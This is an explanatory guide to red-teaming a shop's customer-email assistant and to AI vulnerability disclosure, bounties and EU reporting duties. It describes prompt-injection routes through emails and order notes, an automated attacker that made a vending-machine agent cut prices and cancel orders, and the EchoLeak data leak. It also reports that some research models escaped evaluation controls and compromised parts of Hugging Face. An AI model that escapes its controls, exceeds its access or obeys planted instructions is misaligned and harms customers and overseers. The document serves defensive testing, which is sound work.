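The shop should test a copy of the assistant that contains invented customers and cannot send external mail. Before testing starts, the team and the assistant's owner should agree in writing on the goals, the accounts to use and who can stop a test. Sinha and colleagues recommend that AI red teams adopt such rules of engagement from conventional security. Under these rules, the host organisation defines the scope and what it wants from the report, and the testers stay within the agreed limits and explain how serious each flaw is.

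**Map what the assistant reads.** The useful question about each source is who can write in it:

| Source | Who can write in it | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Email and attachments | Anyone | Trusting mail because its sender is a known customer |
| Order records | Customers, through delivery notes and gift messages | Trusting text because it comes from the shop's own database |
| Help pages | Support staff, and anyone who gets into an editor's account | Assuming that every published rule is genuine |

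The delivery notes are easy to overlook, and a team that tested only email would not find out whether a customer could plant an instruction in an order record. The team should also list the assistant's tools for reading the mailbox, looking up orders and sending replies, and note which data and recipients each tool can reach.

**List the harmful outcomes.** Each needs an actor and a sign that shows whether it happened:

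| Outcome | Actor | How the team can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Another customer's order leaves the shop | Stranger | The reply contains a test customer's order number |
| The assistant writes to someone who did not contact the shop | Stranger | The mail log shows an unexpected recipient |
| Other customers receive a false refund rule | Customer, or intruder in an editor's account | A planted phrase appears in their replies |
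| A customer wrongly hears that a faulty kettle can't go back | Ordinary customer | A support employee compares the reply with the shop's policy |
| A distressed customer gets a harmful reply | Ordinary customer | Two people read the reply and agree |

The list should include actions that look routine. In the public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, the harmful actions were close to the agent's normal work. In one scenario, the harmful action was to mark a message about an important contract deadline as read while sorting a user's mail. The shop's equivalent might be a friendly reply promising an unapproved refund.

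**The team should test for ordinary flaws first.** It should request another customer's order from the lookup tool without going through the model. It should also try forged sender addresses, check the software that opens attachments for outdated components, look for passwords in the system prompt, and find out who can edit the help pages. Sinha and colleagues note that conventional red teams deal with easy weaknesses first because attackers do the same. These tests usually give the same result every time, and a failed test may save a lot of work. For example, if the lookup tool returns any order on request, the team already knows what to repair.

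In its post *AI Red Teaming*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA treats AI red teaming as part of the testing that software teams have done for more than four decades, and advises AI evaluators not to reinvent that testing.

**The team has to attack through the model many times.** It must divide its attempts between trying new attacks and repeating each one. A reasonable start is to write 60 different emails, send each ten times, and then send any that succeeds another 100 times to estimate its success rate. If three of the 60 each work 8% of the time, the first round has about a 92% chance of exposing at least one of them. The emails should vary in language, in where the hostile text appears and in the state of the targeted order.

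The team should judge whether an attack succeeded by the agent's tool calls and the mail it sent, not by its reply, because a hijacked agent can still give an ordinary answer. For this reason, Dziemian and colleagues used software to check the agent's actions in 39 of their 41 scenarios.

**Permissions and logs.** For each successful attack, the team should identify the permission that made it possible, remove it and repeat the attack. It should then give the log to a colleague who has not seen the attack and check that they can work out which email caused the leak, whose data was leaked and when, and which version of the assistant was running. If they can't, the shop would not know whom to warn after a real leak. Outside researchers can't run this test as part of a bounty programme because they have no access to the log.

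After changes, the shop should rerun its regression tests. It should also draw a new map whenever it adds a tool or data source. A new model needs new attacks, because old ones may fail against it for reasons that have little to do with its overall security. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that when OpenAI trained its own automated attacker, attacks developed against one model often failed against others.

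### Automated attackers

GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. It learned through self-play, training at the same time as a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red earned rewards for valid attacks, and the defenders earned rewards for resisting them and finishing their tasks. To keep the attacks realistic, OpenAI let GPT-Red change only what an outsider might control, such as the body of one email or a region of a web page.

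OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) compares the system of that name with human testers on a replica of the competition described above. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%. The scenarios fixed the attacker's goal and the place for the hostile text in advance, so the comparison tested skill at writing attacks but not at deciding what to attack. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find situations or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

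GPT-Red also attacked a working product, an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The agent had accepted a false sign that the message came from an administrator. An application can check a sender's authority in ordinary code, so a conventional security tester would recognise the flaw that this automated attacker exposed.

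OpenAI then used the attacks to train GPT-5.6. It reports that only about one in 2,000 of the attacker's direct injections succeeds against the resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a model should do well against the attacker it trained with. Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 on strong indirect injections and whole types of task that they had kept out of its training. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these attacks, depending on the test. These figures are a better guide to the shop's risk, which comes from indirect injections.

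OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use, so other companies need open tools such as PyRIT or a commercial service. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) reports that testers spend weeks assembling attacks and scoring methods by hand, often longer than they spend testing. It proposes an agent that would cut this work to hours. All three authors work for Dreadnode, which built the agent, but the same problem led Microsoft to write PyRIT.

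A buyer can't easily tell how thorough such a tool is. *AutoPI* (2026) points out that developers of the leading systems judge the variety of their attacks by inspection or use unpublished sets of strategies, so nobody can compare coverage between methods. Wallace and colleagues, for example, judged GPT-Red's attacks to be diverse by reading them. The shop should therefore ask a supplier which outcomes and routes it tested, as well as its overall success rate.

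### OpenAI's Defense Factory

Finding flaws faster helps only if somebody can repair them. In OpenAI's Defense Factory, AI agents do much of the work from discovery to repair. The agents list the company's systems, search them for flaws, reproduce the flaws in isolated copies, find the responsible team and prepare a patch. People review important changes, and a separate check confirms that the deployed fix works.

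It grew out of an internal security sprint that involved more than 250 people and over 100 service areas. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* reports that staff closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. It also gives several percentages:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | 37% of findings were duplicates |
| Reproducing flaws in a running system | 19.5% of findings reproduced |
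| Accuracy after reproduction | 0.81% false positives |
| Finding an owner | Teams accepted 90.6% of assignments |
| Repair | OpenAI reversed 0.53% of fixes |

OpenAI doesn't give the number of findings behind these percentages, which cover software flaws in general, not just flaws in AI features. The findings outside the 19.5% were not necessarily false, because some tests could not run properly until engineers had supplied missing components. The difference between a false finding and one that a test failed to confirm matters even more for the shop, where an attack may fail because of chance, a changed model or a faulty test.

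Any red team would recognise some of the problems. The agents' severity ratings were too broad at first and varied with their instructions, much as attack results did in Feffer and colleagues' experiment. In response, OpenAI kept versions of its instructions and recorded what human reviewers would have decided. It also found that engineers sometimes approved a patch before it had reached every machine, so it now checks the deployed system.

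Agents that look for flaws can cause damage themselves. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* reports that in July 2026 some of the company's research models escaped the controls on an evaluation and used exposed passwords and a chain of flaws to compromise parts of the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The shop's testing agent will be far less capable, but it should still have no real passwords and no access to the live mailbox.

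### What to automate

| Suits automation | Needs a person |
|---|---|
| Sending one email hundreds of times | Choosing which outcomes matter |
| Rewriting a known attack in many forms | Noticing a harm that nobody listed |
| Checking tool calls and recipients | Judging whether a reply misleads or hurts someone |
| Scanning for outdated components | Deciding whether a permission is worth its risk |
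| Grouping likely duplicates | Approving changes to the live system |

A model can also score some of the replies. In Microsoft's experience, this works for simple questions, such as whether a text contains hate speech, but is less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where the team has had to ask specialists. The shop can let a model sort the kettle replies into "probably right" and "probably wrong", as long as a support employee checks a sample of each.

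Red teams risk automating too much. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that tools should make testers more proficient, rather than merely faster, and that relying on tools too heavily reduces testers' control over their work. A tester who only reads a dashboard will probably not think of the delivery notes. It helps to write the first dozen attacks by hand before using a tool to vary them.

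### Skills for testers, triagers and outsiders

Sinha and colleagues recommend adding AI expertise to conventional security teams and security expertise to AI teams. They also discuss the opposing view, that AI systems differ so much from other software that they need separate disclosure centres and bounty programmes. They reply that attackers take the easiest route into a system, whichever part it runs through. This argument is convincing for an assistant with tools, but less so for a model developer worried mainly about dangerous advice. A company like the shop should start with an application security specialist, since most of the repairs it can make are in ordinary code, and then teach that person how models behave.

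People who handle outside reports need many of the same skills, but to a different depth:

| Skill | Red team | Triage staff | Outside researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application security | Follow an attack through tools and permissions | Recognise which check would stop it | Show whose data or account the attack affects |
| Model behaviour | Design varied attacks | Tell bad luck from a changed version | Distinguish a real action from a model's claim to have acted |
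| Statistics | Fix the number of attempts before testing | Interpret a reported success rate | Record every failure |
| Product knowledge | Know how customers and staff use the feature | Know who owns each component | Know the scope and the normal behaviour |
| Languages | Test every language that customers use | Get a translation before closing a report | Explain what foreign text means |
| Particular harms | Bring in specialists to plan and judge tests | Know whom to call and what not to forward | Name the subject and stop |

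Language skills matter because a model's safeguards may not work equally well in every language. Microsoft gave its Phi-3.5 models safety training only in English, then tested them in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The safeguards carried over surprisingly well, but Bullwinkel and colleagues say languages with less training text need more study. If the shop has Finnish customers, somebody who reads Finnish has to judge the replies.

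Sinha and colleagues suggest consulting psychologists or sociologists when testing for psychological harm, and chemists or virologists when testing whether a model will help with weapons. The shop doesn't need any of these specialists permanently. It should arrange in advance for its model supplier to take reports of dangerous advice, and ask a counsellor to review how the assistant answers people in distress.

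Microsoft's guidelines for testing psychological harms, still in development when the study appeared, are a good template for training material. They contain scenarios, examples of acceptable and risky behaviour, and possible harms to users at different levels of severity. The shop could write one page for each outcome on its list, with two acceptable replies and two unacceptable ones, and give the same pages to testers and triage staff. New triagers could then practise on old reports, including valid ones that could not be reproduced at first.

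Testing can also distress the testers. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) compares red teaming with other jobs in which people take on roles, and recommends more secure employment and routines for stepping out of the role after a session. Automation doesn't remove the problem. Feffer and colleagues had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they checked the results of their automated attacks. Testers at the shop should be able to stop or swap tasks without giving a reason.

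### Staffing a team without AI specialists

Many people who do this work have another job. The interviewees in *Organization Matters* included engineers who tested AI systems alongside other tasks, product managers responsible for the testing, and contractors. There is little public evidence on which arrangement works best, partly because companies keep the work confidential, as *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a study based on 22 interviews, observes. The following plan for the shop's first round is therefore a judgement, not a tested formula:

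| Person | Work | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Security engineer, who leads | Map, ordinary flaws, permissions, report | 6 |
| The assistant's developer | Test copy, scripts, logs | 4 |
| Support employee | List of outcomes, customer scenarios, judging replies | 3 |
| Data analyst | Number of attempts, analysis of results | 1 |
| Hired tester | Independent attacks | 5 |

The developer should not lead, because people tend to overlook the assumptions they built into their own software. At the $80 an hour used in the bounty budget, the 14 internal days cost about $9,000. The hired tester's $5,000 is already in that budget. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* prices outside AI red teaming at between $25,000 for basic automated tests and $200,000 for a full assessment. Even $25,000 is about two-thirds of the shop's planned spending on its whole bounty programme. But if nobody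 at the shop knows application security, it should buy that expertise before anything else.

After launch, the team might need half a day for each change to the system prompt and two days for each new model. Twelve prompt changes and three new models in a year would add 12 days, bringing the total to 26 internal days, roughly an eighth of one person's working year.

Someone must also have the authority to order repairs. OpenAI writes that when Britain's AI Security Institute tested its safeguards, the institute's reports led to changes in product code, policy enforcement and classifier training. Different people are usually responsible for each of these. OpenAI's playbook recommends naming an executive sponsor and a delivery lead, and starting with a single workflow. It also suggests measuring how much of the system agents can test, where findings get stuck, and whether deployed fixes close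 the flaws. For the shop, the most informative measure would be the number of days between finding a leak and confirming its repair.

### What red teams and bounties each find

Outsiders bring variety that a small team can't match. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign of levelling off. The $40,000 prize pool works out at less than $5 for each of the 8,648 successes, not counting the cost of running the event. A few skilled participants accounted for a disproportionate share of the results, and a company can't know in advance who they will be.

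A bounty also tests the live product with its real settings, and researchers don't share the staff's assumptions about it. But the researchers have little reason to investigate wrong advice about kettles. A red team can test for such accidents, record failed attempts, find out whether the shop's own staff would notice an attack, and stop a launch.

Besides running bounties and testing internally, OpenAI hires expert red-teaming organisations to try to get past all its defences, as a determined attacker would. The shop can link its own bounty and red team by asking, after each valid bounty report, why the red team missed the flaw. If the outcome was not on the list, the team needs to add it. If it was, the team may have made too few attempts or overlooked a source of text.

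Reports about other companies' products are useful too. Sinha and colleagues describe a flaw that let researchers extract training data from OpenAI's models. OpenAI patched the flaw after the researchers reported it, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

Before launch, the shop can also use its hired tester to estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered. The tester and the internal team should examine the same version separately and compare results only at the end. Suppose the team finds eight flaws and the tester finds six, including four that the team also found. The tester has found half of the team's flaws. If the tester also found about half of the flaws the team missed, there are about 12 in total. Together they found ten, so about two remain undiscovered.

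Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking and releasing some animals, then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. With numbers this small, the estimate is rough and probably too low, because a flaw that is easy for one tester to find is usually easy for another. If the testers found no flaws in common, that would be a clearer warning that many remain, and the shop should then reduce the assistant's permissions or postpone the launch.

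## How AI vulnerability reporting works in practice

Many AI companies have no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked at 264 companies that sell AI products and found no such channel at 96 of them (36%). Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their reporting rules.

### The Edinburgh study of 264 vendors

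The three University of Edinburgh researchers chose companies from product lists in nine AI categories published by Gartner, a market research firm. They looked for each company's policy in security.txt files (where websites conventionally publish their security contact), on the main bounty platforms and through ordinary search engines. They found 168 documents, some of them little more than an email address.

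They sorted the text into 15 elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbour. For the 48 companies that mentioned AI, they also labelled 422 passages by topic. Two of them independently labelled the same 100 passages and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.816. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect, so the labels are fairly reliable.

The sample leaves out companies that only install an AI chatbot on their website, so it would not have included the shop. A preliminary look at smaller vendors that use off-the-shelf AI suggested that their policies did not yet cover AI flaws, so the share among companies like the shop is probably well below 18%.

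About 40% of the 264 companies ran a bounty programme and 16% accepted reports without paying for them. Another 21 companies gave only a contact address. Companies that supply models did best, with only 8% lacking a channel, compared with 68% of those selling platforms for data science and machine learning. The 168 companies with a channel treated AI reports in five ways:

| Treatment of AI reports | Companies | Examples |
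|---|---|---|
| Encourages them, with detailed rules | 9 | Google, Microsoft, Anthropic |
| Lists AI products or flaws in an ordinary policy | 29 | Adobe, GitLab, Nvidia |
| Sends them to a separate, unpaid channel | 8 | OpenAI, GitHub |
| Has a policy that doesn't mention AI | 115 | Cursor, Zoom |
| Refuses them | 7 | Tripadvisor, Nubank |

Piao and colleagues call the first three groups "proactive" (17% of the whole sample) and the fourth "silent" (44%). They label the seven refusals and the 96 companies that have no channel "restrictive" (39%). That label makes the industry seem more hostile than it is, since 93% of the group had simply not set up a channel. Companies in the silent group may still accept reports about AI flaws. Cursor's policy doesn't mention AI, but the company has fixed a flaw that let a prompt injection run code through its coding agent.

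Some of the examples are already out of date. OpenAI has since opened its paid safety programme, and GitHub now accepts some prompt injections in Copilot.

### Which flaws the policies accept

The study's text gives conflicting acceptance rates for harmful output and hallucination, so the shares below come directly from its counts. Each count is a mention in a company's policy:

| Flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
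|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Failure of authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Companies accept a flaw most readily when they define it by the security boundary it breaks. This matches the distinction Microsoft and Red Hat make, but the sample is so small that if one more company excluded prompt injection, the acceptance rate would fall from 71% to 67%.

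The categories also overlap. Google excludes prompt injection by name but accepts attacks that leak a victim's data, so a researcher reporting the shop's leak would probably have a better chance than the 71% suggests. Reliability may be a bigger obstacle. Five companies cited a lack of reproducibility as a reason for excluding AI flaws, and an attack that works 8% of the time could be rejected for that reason, whatever it exposed.

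Only 33 programmes published what they pay for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same rates as for other flaws, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most others of similar severity, and four paid less. No programme's top reward for an AI flaw exceeded its top reward for a conventional one. Most of these programmes therefore pay roughly the same for AI and conventional flaws that cause the same harm.

Policies that mentioned AI were more likely than the rest to include a safe harbour (67% against 18%) and to commit to response times (65% against 31%). Mentioning AI probably didn't cause either difference, because companies with more detailed policies are more likely to cover any given topic. Across the whole sample, only about one company in five promised researchers any legal protection.

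### Policies, incidents and actual conduct

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Of 1,130 incidents up to December 2024, they could link about 320 to companies in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of these and misinformation 15%. Only about 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems.

The database relies heavily on news stories, and a chatbot that insults people is more likely to make the news than a data leak that a company fixed quietly. Many incidents also have no flaw that an engineer could repair. The database therefore doesn't show that bounty programmes cover the wrong flaws. The researchers recommend that companies at least track content reports, though they don't argue that companies should pay for them. The shop's "report this answer" button would let it track them.

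The study's main limitation is that a company may behave better or worse than its published policy. For example, a company with an excellent policy might ignore the reports it receives. The researchers also could not read the scope of ten bounty programmes because those programmes were private. Policies change quickly too, and at least 20 companies changed their rules on AI in 2024.

The study's timeline is less reliable than its counts. It gives two dates for the software company Asana's note on prompt injection, March 2020 and June 2020, both before the term came into use in 2022.

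A better measure would be how many valid reports of AI vulnerabilities each company received and answered, and how many of those vulnerabilities it fixed. Bounty platforms hold much of that information. HackerOne's figure of 130% more reports in a year covers vulnerabilities of every kind and doesn't show what happened to the reports. It also comes from a company that sells bug bounty services.

### EchoLeak, from report to public record

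EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant for work and school accounts. An outsider could send an email that made Copilot leak company data it had access to, without the recipient doing anything. The flaw resembled the shop's leak, but Copilot could access far more than orders.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Aim Labs, the research team of the security firm Aim Security, reports the flaw to Microsoft |
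| May 2025 | Microsoft completes the fix |
| 11 June 2025 | Aim Labs publishes its findings |

These dates come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft took three to five months to finish the repair, depending on the exact days. Aim withheld the details until then, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025).

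Microsoft gave the flaw the identifier CVE-2025-32711. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft rated it critical, with a CVSS score of 9.3, and told customers they didn't need to do anything. In its one-sentence official description, Microsoft called the flaw "AI command injection" and said that an unauthorized outsider could use it to obtain information remotely.

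The public record adds little to that. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, a copy of the record in a public database, lists the affected product as Microsoft 365 Copilot and the affected version as "-". With installed software, an administrator can check the version on each computer against the versions in the record. Copilot's customers couldn't do this, because they all used whatever Microsoft was running that day. They can't tell from the record when the flaw appeared, when it went away or whether a later change brought it back.

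Most of what the public knows about EchoLeak therefore comes from Aim's own report. The flaw drew attention because Aim called it the first zero-click AI vulnerability, and a security firm gains from publishing such a finding. A researcher who had signed a non-disclosure agreement, or who only wanted the money, might have published nothing, leaving the public with little more than one sentence about the flaw.

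### When an AI flaw gets a CVE

Organisations authorised by the CVE programme assign the identifiers. Large vendors usually assign them for their own products, so they also make the first decision on whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability. The programme's rules don't allow an assigner to refuse an identifier solely because the product is a cloud service or uses AI. But a vendor can still decide that a behaviour, such as answering a forbidden question, isn't a vulnerability.

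An AI flaw is most likely to get a CVE when it is in software that customers install, such as a coding tool or a library for running models, because customers have to update their own copies. For flaws in hosted services, it depends on the vendor. Since June 2024, Microsoft has issued CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers have nothing to install, which is why EchoLeak has one. OpenAI generally assigns none to flaws on its own servers, so the same kind of leak there could have no public record.

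Companies have ordinary reasons for this silence. When a company repairs its own server, it has no update to distribute and so no need to explain one. It may also change the model, the system prompt and the filters several times a month and not know which change stopped the attack. Publishing details of a mitigated flaw is also risky if the attack still works once in a hundred attempts.

When a company doesn't publish a flaw, red teams at other companies may not know to test for it, and customers can't judge which supplier has the better record. Counts of AI-related CVEs are also misleading, since a company that publishes every critical flaw will look worse than one that publishes nothing.

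A CVE would be of little use here because the shop's assistant runs on the shop's own servers and nobody else has a copy to update. A short public notice would help more. The shop has already promised to list each change to the assistant with its date, and it can add a line such as "Until 3 May, an email from a stranger could make the assistant disclose another customer's order". That helps other companies without explaining how to carry out the attack.

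### When one flaw affects several companies

EchoLeak got one CVE for one product, but the weakness behind it was more common. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. One CVE can cover a faulty library that two products share, but if two companies' assistants follow planted instructions for the same general reason, each company has its own flaw, and fixing one does not fix the other.

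A researcher who notices the shared weakness then has to contact every company separately. Piao and colleagues cite the experience of Boucher and colleagues, who found that an almost invisible change to a text could mislead commercial language systems from several suppliers. Boucher's team received little response to its reports, and most of the suppliers did not fix the problem at the time.

In conventional security, a researcher can ask a coordination centre to help. The best known is CERT/CC, which also drafted the agent classification described earlier. It contacts the affected vendors, passes information between them and tries to agree on a publication date.

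CERT/CC has also begun to coordinate the disclosure of AI vulnerabilities. In April 2025 it published a note on two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several companies, although most bounty policies that mention jailbreaks exclude them. *Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems* (Householder, Sarvepalli, Havrilla and colleagues, 2024) describes its staff's experience. Citing that work, Piao and colleagues write that AI flaws often depend on probabilistic behaviour and fall outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify, report and repair. A coordinator needs to know whether a vendor is affected, and an answer such as "in about 3% of attempts, with last week's model" is harder to act on than a yes or no.

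*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader system. Researchers would submit AI flaws in a standard format. Companies would run disclosure programmes that accept reports of more than security flaws and protect researchers legally. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone it concerns, including the model's developer and the companies that build on the model.

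The standard format is the easiest part to adopt, since a company can use it without permission. It would also save work, because a report that states the model version, the conditions and the number of attempts is useful to any company that receives it.

Disclosure is harder when the same attack works on many products. Suppose the email that fools the shop's assistant also works on other assistants built on the same model. The model has one supplier and the mail connector has one maker, so a coordinator could tell both in confidence. But thousands of companies may have given their assistants too much access to customer records. Nobody could tell them all privately, and one would probably leak the attack. In that case, it is better to publish the fix, which is to restrict lookups to the sender's own records, and keep the email confidential.

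Until such a system exists, reports about shared models will depend on application makers. Piao and colleagues recommend that these makers either forward relevant reports to the model provider or name the AI services they use and direct researchers to those providers' policies. The shop has chosen to forward reports, which is easier for the researcher. It should also tell the researcher when it has forwarded a report and whether the provider has replied.

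### Permission to test

Even when a company wants reports, researchers may be breaking the law or a contract to produce them. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits access to computers without authorisation, and AI companies' terms commonly forbid attempts to bypass their safeguards. CyberScoop reports that the US Department of Justice announced four years ago that it would no longer seek charges under that law against people doing good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it doesn't clearly cover testing a chatbot for racial bias, which may not count as security research.

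Most researchers are more likely to lose an account than to be sued. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre says that researchers fear losing access for violating terms of service, which has already happened at many companies, and that some worry about their chances of working there later. Companies give explicit permission through selective research access programmes, but these leave out people without the right connections.

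Account bans are a particular problem for research on intermittent flaws. A good report requires the researcher to send the shop's assistant 100 hostile emails, which an automated abuse detector cannot distinguish from an attack.

*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, February 2025) found no major developer of foundation models (large models that others build on) that comprehensively protected outside evaluation. The developers' policies often discouraged it.

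HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research the following January. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorised work. The AI safe harbour covers tests that an ordinary security safe harbour might not, such as probing a model for unintended output or ways to bypass its safety measures.

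According to HackerOne's customer guide, *Safe Harbor*, new programmes automatically get the older safe harbour for conventional security research but have to switch on the AI version themselves. Once they do, only HackerOne's staff can switch it off. This protects researchers from a company that changes its mind after an embarrassing report.

The guide also sets out three principles that any company could copy, whether or not it uses HackerOne:

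- Protection should apply to all good-faith research that the researcher discloses ethically, including work done before the researcher accepted any terms.
- The company should not decide alone whether somebody acted in good faith.
- The company should not withdraw protection retroactively because of a later disagreement.

The last principle matters most for AI flaws because researchers often misjudge what is in scope. Someone who reports a jailbreak to a programme that excludes jailbreaks should keep their account, even though they won't be paid.

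Adopting the safe harbour doesn't widen a programme's scope, and it applies only to AI systems that the company owns or controls. The shop controls its assistant but not the model behind it. If a researcher attacks the assistant, the hostile text reaches the supplier's servers through the shop's account, and the supplier might suspend that account for abuse. Before it opens the programme, the shop should get the supplier's written permission and agree on a way to mark test traffic. The paired test accounts make the marking fairly easy, since the shop knows which addresses the researchers will use.

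The shop can also expose the researcher when it forwards a report. GitHub may send an affected third party the substance of a report, without identifying details, but only after telling the researcher and getting the third party's promise not to take legal action. It passes on a name or email address only with the researcher's written permission. The shop could adopt the same rule for reports it sends to its model supplier, but it would then have to remove the test account's details from the transcript.

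Clear authorisation can also help the company. HackerOne's guide notes that some privacy laws distinguish authorised from unauthorised access, so permission may help show that a test was not a reportable data breach. That argument is much stronger if the researcher saw only invented orders.

### What EU law requires companies to report

So far, everything in this process has been voluntary. In the European Union, some companies must now also report certain vulnerabilities and incidents to the authorities:

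| Law | Who must report | What | To whom | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of products with digital elements | Actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | National incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 11 September 2026 |
| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model's provider | Serious incidents | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Already applies, except to models on the market before 2 August 2025, which have until 2 August 2027 |
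| AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | Serious incidents | National market surveillance authority or, for some systems, the AI Office | In effect, 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

**The Cyber Resilience Act** has the tightest deadlines. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an exploited vulnerability or severe incident, and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident. The manufacturer reports once, through the platform described in ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, and the national team passes the notification to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available.

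The EU Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report, although NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* says "all entities" must. Many AI features are outside the law. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance, an app people install on their phones is a product with digital elements, which the law covers. A service they use only through a web browser normally isn't, unless it supports the functions of such a product.

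The shop's assistant answers email from the shop's own servers, so on its own it is probably outside the Act. That could change if the shop released a phone app with a chat window that relied on the assistant. The app would be a product, and the assistant might count as its "remote data processing" because the app couldn't perform one of its functions without the assistant. A company should check whether the Act applies whenever it adds an existing AI feature to an app.

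A bounty report doesn't normally trigger the duty. A vulnerability is "actively exploited" only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission, and a researcher who tests with invented customers is not such an actor. But if an engineer at a company covered by the Act follows up the report by searching the logs for similar emails and finds that a stranger has already used the trick, the 24-hour period begins.

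Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* points out that outside evidence of exploitation, such as a customer complaint or a media report, also starts the reporting period. Triage staff at such a company therefore need to check every confirmed flaw for earlier exploitation and know whom to call, even at a weekend, if they find any.

A manufacturer must report a flaw in a third-party component, such as a mail connector, only if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. From December 2027, when the rest of the Act takes effect, manufacturers will also have to tell a component's maintainer about vulnerabilities they find in it, unless they can confirm that the maintainer already knows. This will require some of the forwarding that Piao and colleagues recommend, at least for products the Act covers.

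**The AI Act** currently places its main incident duty on the developers of the most powerful models. They must document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures, under the provision quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists a later deadline for older models. The shop doesn't develop a model, but its supplier may have this duty, which is another reason to forward reports of dangerous output promptly.

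The European Union's duty to report incidents with high-risk AI systems seems not to apply in practice until December 2027 for systems used in listed sensitive areas, such as hiring, and August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, an online copy of the law, gives 2 August 2026 as the start date. The amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026 didn't postpone that article, but they did postpone the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Systems already on the market when those rules take effect will be covered only if their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

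The amendments also change who receives some of these reports. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office will supervise most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. Providers of high-risk systems in those groups will report to the AI Office, which will inform the national authority.

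An assistant that answers questions about orders is unlikely to be high-risk, so the shop probably has no incident to report under either Act. Its most likely legal duty is under the General Data Protection Regulation. If a stranger has obtained customers' names and addresses, the shop normally has 72 hours from discovery to tell its data protection authority, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The shop will need its logs for that notification, which must describe whose data leaked and what the shop has done about it.
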